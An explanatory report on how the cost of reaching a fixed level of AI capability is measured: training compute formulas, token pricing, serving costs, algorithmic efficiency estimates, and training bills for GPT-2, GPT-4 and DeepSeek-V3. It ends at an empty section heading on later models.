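# The Cost of Reaching a Fixed Level of AI Capability: Training Compute, List Prices and Real Inference Costs

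## What it means to price a fixed level of AI capability

The price of a fixed level of AI capability is what it costs, at a given date, to reach a stated standard of performance. The standard is usually a score on a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models to compare them. A score held constant from year to year is a capability threshold. For example, the threshold might be answering half the questions on a science test correctly. One can then compare the cost of the cheapest model with that score in 2024 and in 2025 to measure the change in price, much as a statistician tracks the price of the same basket of groceries.

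Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the cost of training frontier language models (the most capable ones of their day) has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. But the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen. Epoch AI's series of list prices shows that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the cost of running a benchmark at a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

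The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, as Gundlach and colleagues show with a simple calculation. If the price of running a model falls tenfold, but improving the record score by 1% requires running it a hundred times as much, then the new record costs ten times what the old one did, while matching the old record costs a tenth of what it used to.

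Forecasters want fixed-score prices because they help estimate when a capability will become cheap enough to spread beyond the organisations that first paid for it, and when AI will undercut human labour at a given job. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the spread of a capability an "access effect". The same efficiency improvements also produce a "performance effect", in which an unchanged budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead while everyone else reaches the level those spenders had earlier.

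The evidence on labour is less settled. Cunningham (2026) argued in *Expenditure on Agents* that AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, mostly either do a job more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. If that holds, the date when agents can compete for most jobs depends on their ability and little on their price. The philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that the newest agents will become less competitive with human workers if their cost grows faster than the length of the tasks they can finish. His concern is with frontier agents, whereas a fixed-score price tracks what the same ability costs in the years after it first appears.

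METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, defines *s(x)* as the score a model achieves when someone spends *x* on it. Most published results report the score at a fixed level of spending. A fixed-score price is the smallest *x* at which *s(x)* reaches a target score. The same calculation works for people, so if a human expert needs $200 to reach the target and the model needs $5, the model is 40 times cheaper at that score. METR also defines an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents.

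The measure does not capture increases in the highest score models can reach, because it yields a finite price only for models that can reach the target. METR sees some reason to think that new models matter most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached on any budget.

### Training, inference and tokens

A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

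Most leading companies keep their models' parameters private and sell access. Others publish them, and any firm with suitable chips can run these open-weight models and sell access to them. Competition between such firms should keep the price close to the cost of the hardware, which is why Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight prices to try to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. Open-weight models reach a given capability later than private ones. In cybersecurity, for instance, the lag was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

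"The cost of AI" can refer to any of five quantities: training compute, training money, list price, task cost and serving cost. They have different units, different people pay them, and they can move in opposite directions.

### Training compute and training money

Training compute is the number of operations that go into training a model. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

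training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the 6 in an appendix. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as many operations, or 4, which brings the total to 6.

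Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the formula to estimate its training compute at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula should include only these active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the much smaller Qwen model. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the figure about thirtyfold.

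The formula is rough even when the inputs are right. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counts each operation for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and gets totals 12% to 20% above the formula's. That difference hardly matters when the quantity of interest changes several-fold in a year. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes answers and learns from their grades, is a bigger complication. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another to check them against a reference copy of the model, and then the ordinary training step. These take 2, 2 and 6 operations per parameter, or about 10 in total, for every token the model writes. An outside estimate based only on the size of the original text collection omits all of them.

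Training money is what those operations cost. To get from one to the other one needs the price of computation:

training money = training FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar

If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Qwen3-8B would take about 1.2 million chip-hours and cost about $2.4 million. The chip's speed and rental price are assumed, and Alibaba's actual bill may have been quite different. The estimate covers only the final training run, not salaries, experiments or failed attempts. If chips double in performance per dollar, the cost of the run halves but the compute it uses does not change. Pilz and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in training cost to both cheaper operations and better algorithms, of which only better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given performance.

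### List price, task cost and serving cost

The most visible figure for a model on sale is its list price, the published charge per million tokens. Providers usually set one rate for input, the text the user sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. OpenAI charged $30 for input and $60 for output for GPT-4 at its release in 2023. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 it charged $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2.

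A list price is a rate, like an hourly wage, and a buyer also needs to know how many hours the job takes. Task cost combines the two:

task cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The output here includes thinking tokens, which many models generate while reasoning. The buyer pays for these tokens, usually without seeing them. Chen and colleagues compare token pricing to hourly work, where an efficient worker with a higher rate can still cost less overall.

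Failed attempts add to the cost of a correct answer. If one attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a buyer who can recognise a right answer and keeps trying will spend 40 cents on average to get one. Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed this measure in 2025 as the "cost-of-pass", which METR defines as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A model with a low list price can still have a high cost-of-pass if it often fails.

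Serving cost is what the provider itself spends to produce the tokens. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate:

inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The money depends on how many tokens the hardware turns out in an hour:

serving cost per token = hardware cost per hour ÷ tokens per hour

Cost depends on memory access as well as the FLOP figure, as Erdil (2025) explains in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. To produce a token, a chip must both read the model's parameters from memory and do the arithmetic, and the slower of the two limits its speed. One read can serve many users at once, so the number of users who share it, called the batch size, greatly affects the cost.

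An Nvidia H100 chip can read the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, in about 5 milliseconds. With one user, each reading yields one token, so the chip produces about 200 tokens a second, or 720,000 an hour. At the rent of $2 an hour that Erdil assumes, a million tokens cost about $2.80. With a hundred users, each reading yields a hundred tokens and the cost drops below 3 cents. The arithmetic per token, 16 billion operations, is the same in both cases. Real services fall short of this ideal because long conversations also take up memory and chips sometimes stand idle, but memory bandwidth is frequently the bottleneck in inference, according to Epoch AI. An outsider who knows a model's size but not its traffic can easily misjudge its serving cost by a large factor.

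### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a provider charges $10 per million output tokens in year 1 for a model that uses 2,000 output tokens on each test question. Ignoring input tokens, each question costs 2 cents. In year 2, another model gets the same score at $1 per million output tokens, but it reasons at greater length and uses 10,000 tokens per question, so each question costs 1 cent. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost per question has only halved.

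The example can also include a discount and a serving cost. The buyer in year 2 can wait overnight for the answers and gets half off, so the bill is half a cent. Both providers rent hardware at $2 an hour, and that hardware produces 1 million tokens an hour in year 1 and 5 million in year 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price per million output tokens | $10 | $1 | 10 times lower |
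| Output tokens per question | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 times higher |
| Task cost at list price | 2 cents | 1 cent | 2 times lower |
| Buyer's bill after the discount | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | 4 times lower |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $2 | $0.40 | 5 times lower |
| Serving cost per question | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents | none |

The cost of this score has fallen tenfold, fourfold, twofold or not at all, and each answer is correct for some purpose. "Realised cost" is especially ambiguous, since it could mean the 0.5 cents the buyer pays or the 0.4 cents the provider spends. "Realised price" is a safer term for the average a buyer pays per token after all discounts, which here is 50 cents per million in year 2. The prices alone don't show that the buyer's gain in this example comes entirely out of the provider's margin, which shrinks from 1.6 cents a question to 0.1.

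Token use can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Token prices alone would have shown a rise.

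### From yearly factors to halving times

Some authors report the decline as a factor per year and others as the time in which the cost halves. If the decline is steady, the conversion is:

halving time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (yearly factor)

A cost that falls tenfold each year halves about every 3.6 months (12 × log₁₀ 2). The halving time is 7.6 months for a yearly factor of 3, 5.2 months for a factor of 5, and 1.8 months for a factor of 100, so estimates that are far apart as yearly factors can be fairly close as halving times. The yearly factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the halving time in months. For example, a cost that halves every two months falls 64-fold in a year.

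Savings measured over periods other than a year should also be converted to annual rates. The threefold saving on FrontierMath took eight months, which corresponds to 3 to the power of 12/8, or about 5.2 times a year. That rate is based on two models and one score, and a different pair of models could easily have given a different rate.

Small disagreements about how fast prices fall grow quickly when projected forward. Epoch AI imagines a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If the price falls tenfold each year, it is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If the price falls fivefold each year, it is still $2,000 after two years.

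## Compute needed to train to a fixed score, from image recognition to GPT-2

The earliest clean measurement of the training compute needed to reach a fixed score comes from image recognition. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet reached a new level of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and started the current wave of interest in neural networks. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute it took to train later networks to match AlexNet's score. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images.

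The two OpenAI researchers took public code for about a dozen later designs, trained most of them from scratch, and noted when each one first matched AlexNet. The compute up to that point is:

training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the images

By 2019 a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. Some designs improved one of these figures but worsened the other. GoogLeNet made 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it needed 4.3 times less computation overall. Over the seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient in the same period.

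Small choices in training can change the measured saving considerably. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the saving 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the later networks' adjustments during training. This hardly changed the final accuracy, but it often made a network look two to four times more efficient, a difference equal to one to three years of progress at the measured rate.

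They still think 44 is too low. The designers of the later networks tuned them for the best final accuracy, and nobody but AlexNet's makers had tried hard to reach 79.1% with little compute. Like every fixed-score series, this one also starts with the first model to reach the score, so it misses whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over a scaled-up version of older methods.

The compute needed to reach a higher ImageNet score halved at a similar rate, every 17 months, but in machine translation it fell 61-fold in only three years. The dollar cost of training can fall faster than the compute, because better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware also reduce it. In DAWNBench, a public contest, entrants cut the cost of training to the same higher ImageNet score from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The compute needed for that score had fallen only tenfold, over four years.

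Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also studied ImageNet, using a statistical model that divides progress among compute, data and algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a 9-month halving time reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 650, a 25-month one by 10, and a 4-month one by 2 million. The 44-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown measured is inside that range, so the two studies are consistent, but the range is too wide to be much use in a forecast. Its slow end is close to the two-year doubling of Moore's law, so the data don't quite rule out that algorithms improved no faster than chips.

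### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the statistical approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two bodies of text long used as tests. The score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. Ho and colleagues added the date:

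loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

Fitting the formula to the data gives the six constants A, B, α, β, a and b. If a and b are positive, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text performs each year as if both had grown. Training FLOP is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so "effective compute" grows at the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective tokens. If each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

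The paper's central estimate of 8.4 months means that the real compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 down to 1.8 a year. MIT CSAIL, where several of the authors worked, reported no sign that the rate was speeding up or slowing down.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept one that predicted held-out results well. In that version, a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. But versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted almost as well, so the published results were not enough to determine whether better algorithms had helped large models more than small ones. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of date and size. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could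 shrink the estimated progress about tenfold.

### Savings that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *The Price of Progress*, reports experiments on a small modern language model. The researchers undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, including the move from an older type of network, they reduced it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding generous estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better training data, still gives less than 100-fold, whereas the rate that Ho and colleagues found implies about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

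Most of the missing progress seems to appear only in large models. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. Transformers, which process many tokens at once, then replaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds in a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a poor loss to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage.

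The other large saving came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in compute on a bigger model. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. At the 2023 scale, this cuts the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, bringing the total reduction to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where factors add up.

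The 3,360-fold saving compares a 2023 model with a hypothetical LSTM of the same quality, which nobody could have afforded to train in 2012. For a score that someone had already reached by then, the saving is much closer to the small-scale figure, which Gundlach and colleagues put at perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years.

Whether efficiency appears to improve can depend on which model is used for comparison. Suppose that developers build ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new size. But they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size, so the growth rate under that comparison is zero.

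The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from experiments in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of either curve would change it considerably. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in both directions, the two big changes still explained most of the gain. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

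*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but explains it differently. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If so, a freeze on compute might push researchers towards methods that help at a constant size, and the past decade's record would be a poor guide to how many such methods exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if progress depends on scale, the saving in compute can differ between capability levels, so no single yearly rate describes them all.

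### Training rates against inference rates

The compute needed to train a model to a given score and the compute needed to run a model at that score may fall at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found limited evidence of this in image recognition. For networks with AlexNet's accuracy, the compute needed to run them halved about every 15 months, and the compute needed to train them halved about every 16.

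Tadepalli (2026) made the comparison for language models in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips, and one input is how fast the compute needed for a fixed task falls. For inference, Tadepalli uses the estimate from *The Price of Progress*, a factor of about 3 a year, which excludes the part of the fall in prices that comes from cheaper hardware.

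| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all changes | Loss at 2023 scale | 2.1 times | 11 months |
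| Gundlach and colleagues, without the two big changes | Loss at any scale | 1.09 times | about 8 years |
| Inference, as used by Tadepalli | Score on a science benchmark | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 7 months |

Tadepalli concludes that the training and inference measurements agree. The central estimates are close, but with intervals this wide it would be hard for them to disagree. The exception is the 1.09, which Tadepalli includes in the average with a weight of one sixth. Using the 1.09 is an odd choice because it leaves out the transformer, which greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Using the full 2.1 would raise the average from about 2.5 to about 2.8 times a year. Tadepalli calculates that uncertainty about this one rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether a runaway acceleration occurs.

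The two rates could also diverge because a developer can use more training compute to make inference at a fixed score cheaper. A small model trained for much longer can match a bigger one and cost less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model to a tenth in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

### GPT-2 in dollars

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that it originally cost about $43,000 to train, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat, Karpathy's open-source program, beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, which cost $73 at $24 an hour for the machine. The cost had fallen about 600-fold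 in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year.

The score is CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks, on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565. A new training dataset helped cut the record time for reaching that score to 2.02 hours in early March. Five days later, changes that an AI system had found by experimenting on a smaller model cut it to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. That run costs about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 figure. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a run of 1.65 hours on 14 March, which would cost about $40.

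In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach separates the effect of cheaper chips from other savings in an earlier stage of this fall in cost, from the original GPT-2 in 2019 to Karpathy's $672 reproduction in 2024. Chips delivered roughly 10 times as many operations per dollar, and the reproduction used about a third as many operations. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 mainly to software that keeps the chips busier.

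One can do the same for the January 2026 run, because nanochat prints its operation count. If GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, its training took about 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 21 times less |
| FLOP per dollar | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 28 times more |
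| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590 times less |

On these figures, cheaper operations contributed slightly more than better algorithms and data. Of the 28-fold fall in the cost of an operation, chips account for a factor of 11 to 13, based on manufacturers' peak speeds and the rental prices of the time, and fuller use of the chips accounts for a little over 2. The factor for fuller use probably understates the work involved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep faster chips as busy as before, and that this effort isn't counted as progress.

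The estimate of 9 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-2's training is the weak point. OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and later papers give 12, 20 or 100 passes. Gundlach assumes 10, partly because 20 would imply that software used its chips less well in 2024 than in 2019. That is reasonable, but it means the compute estimate depends partly on an assumption about how well software used the chips. Gundlach thinks the true figure could be three times higher or lower, so the saving in computation could be anywhere from 7-fold to about 60-fold. The drop in total cost would stay the same.

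The NanoGPT speedrun avoids part of this problem by keeping the hardware constant. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text. METR (2026) reports that they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold reduction. At $24 an hour for all eight GPUs, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents.

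That is a factor of 6.5 a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing work. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly from existing papers and software, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. According to Gundlach, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, averaged over the whole period since 2019. The experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress imply almost the same rate for models of about this size. The contest does not allow better training data, and with a rough allowance for data, Gundlach's figure rises to a factor of 2.2 a year.

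### Same score, different model

Anyone with $50 and an afternoon can check these re-runs, because the code is public, the leaderboard gives the exact commands, and the target score is fixed. Few other figures on the cost of AI can be checked this way.

Scores also vary from run to run. When Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times with identical settings, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven fell short of GPT-2's. The record stood because the average was just high enough. A cost "to reach GPT-2" is therefore the cost of a run that reaches it about half the time, and reaching it reliably would require somewhat longer training.

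A matching score also doesn't establish that two models are equally capable. Nanochat's contributors keep whatever raises its CORE score, whereas OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to do well on CORE, which did not exist in 2019. The AlexNet study had the opposite bias, because nobody had tuned the later networks for the target. The choice of training text can have a similar effect. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage, with less than a third as much training text. Gundlach suspects that the new text, from educational web pages, may simply have resembled the test more closely. Two models with equal averages can also differ in what they know and which tasks they fail.

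The price of a run also omits the cost of working out how to do it. Each further 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun saves about half a cent on a 57-cent run, but METR estimates that it takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

It is harder to judge how well results at this size apply to larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that began in the speedrun, was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. The nanochat project accepts only changes that also work for its larger and smaller models. But Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects some of its improvements not to work in larger models. The largest saving of the past decade, the move to transformers, was also far smaller in the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained than in their estimate for large ones. Nobody outside the leading companies can afford to retrain one of their largest models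 as a check, so outsiders have to estimate the training costs from what the developers disclose.

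## Training bills for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and later models

When a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, the usual formula gives its training compute. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, so Epoch AI can estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with little uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these numbers for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from the hardware or, if that is unknown, from the model's test scores.

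### Chip time and test scores

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run sustains. It falls below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

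GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, makes a good example because so much about it leaked. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, reported that July that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With the middle values:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

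Epoch AI, which also worked from the hardware and the length of the run, arrived at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

Without the leaked details, the estimate of training compute would be much less precise. An outsider who knew the number of chips, but only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% and that the run lasted between 75 and 115 days, would place the total between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The upper figure is 2.6 times the lower because the range for utilisation spans a factor of 1.7 and the range for duration a factor of 1.5.

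Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" compute estimate, a class with an error of up to 31-fold in either direction. That range seems too wide for GPT-4. Its upper end would exceed the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, and the evidence on GPT-4 is much better than for some other models in the class, whose developers reveal only that they trained for "months" or on "trillions" of data points.

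When nothing is known about the hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores as a last resort. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

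The method can be expected to overestimate the training compute of an efficient model, because it treats the benefits of better training as evidence of more training. The estimates are therefore useless for measuring algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI tells users of its data to exclude them from such analyses. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they reason before answering.

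A few estimates of training compute are derived from training costs. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI converts this into 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using that range to estimate the model's cost would be circular.

### GPT-4 at $40 million, $78 million and more than $100 million

OpenAI and Google do not disclose what their leading models cost to train (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). But three figures for GPT-4 circulate, and people often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

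| Figure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About $40 million (Cottier and colleagues) | The final run's share of the cost of buying the hardware, plus energy | Staff, experiments, a cloud company's profit |
| $78 million (Stanford's AI Index) | The final run at cloud rental prices | Staff, experiments |
| "More than" $100 million (Sam Altman) | Unspecified | Unspecified |

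*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest figure, $40 million. It spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, charges the run for the hours it used, and adds 23% for networking, plus the cost of electricity. The 2024 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, estimated that renting the chips would have cost $78 million. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 took about 57 million chip-hours, so the two estimates work out at about $0.70 and $1.37 per chip-hour.

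Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap across all the models they studied, with estimates based on rental prices about twice as high. They think rental prices overstate the bill because big developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

At an MIT event in April 2023, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He replied that it was more than that, without saying what the number covered. If it covered the whole project, it is compatible with the lower estimates. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of developing four models, including GPT-4, from the early experiments on. Staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost, and energy for only 2% to 6%. If experiments doubled GPT-4's $40 million for hardware and energy, and staff made up 40% of the total, the project would have cost about $133 million.

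Rental estimates are easier to compare over time. The cloud company Lambda estimated the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $4.6 million in 2020, which makes GPT-4 about 17 times as expensive less than three years later. That fits the growth of two to three times a year that Cottier and colleagues report in their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* They calculated that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027 at that pace.

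### DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 as an open-weight model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Training the model to handle longer text took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million.

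DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Given the reported chip-hours, this implies the chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is typical. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process at twice that peak speed. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 35% of the 8-bit peak would have estimated twice as much compute.

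*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted from DeepSeek-V3's design that training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of the figure DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it assumed a lower rent per chip-hour. DeepSeek's claim about chip-hours is therefore credible, but the dollar figure depends heavily on the assumed rent.

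DeepSeek said the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes one component to see how much it contributed). The company also did not pay the $2 rental rate per chip-hour, since it trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips alone would have cost about $61 million to buy.

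In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both this estimate and the $5.576 million figure could be right, though many readers took the larger number as proof that the smaller one was false. The $1.6 billion covers everything the company had bought, which it could use for years to research many models and serve customers. The $5.576 million is the price of repeating one training run on rented chips when the method is already known, so it understates the cost of becoming a company that can train such a model.

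DeepSeek made R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, by giving V3 further training with reinforcement learning. In September 2025 the company reported in *Nature* that this took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour. About $202,000 of that paid for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. Including the V3 run brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times the $294,000.

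At rental prices, the final training run cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a factor of 14. This is a fairer comparison than the one news reports often make, between DeepSeek's $5.6 million and Altman's $100 million. V3 used about 6.4 times less compute, and a lower price per operation accounts for the rest of the 14-fold difference. V3 outscores the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, so 14 is if anything an underestimate of how much the cost of reaching GPT-4's level fell in the 21 months between the two releases. Over that period, the cost fell by a factor of about 4.5 a year and the compute by about 2.9 a year. The compute figure is close to the central estimate of 2.7 that Ho and colleagues derived from older models. These rates come from only one pair of models, and the GPT-4 figures rely on a leak.

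### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

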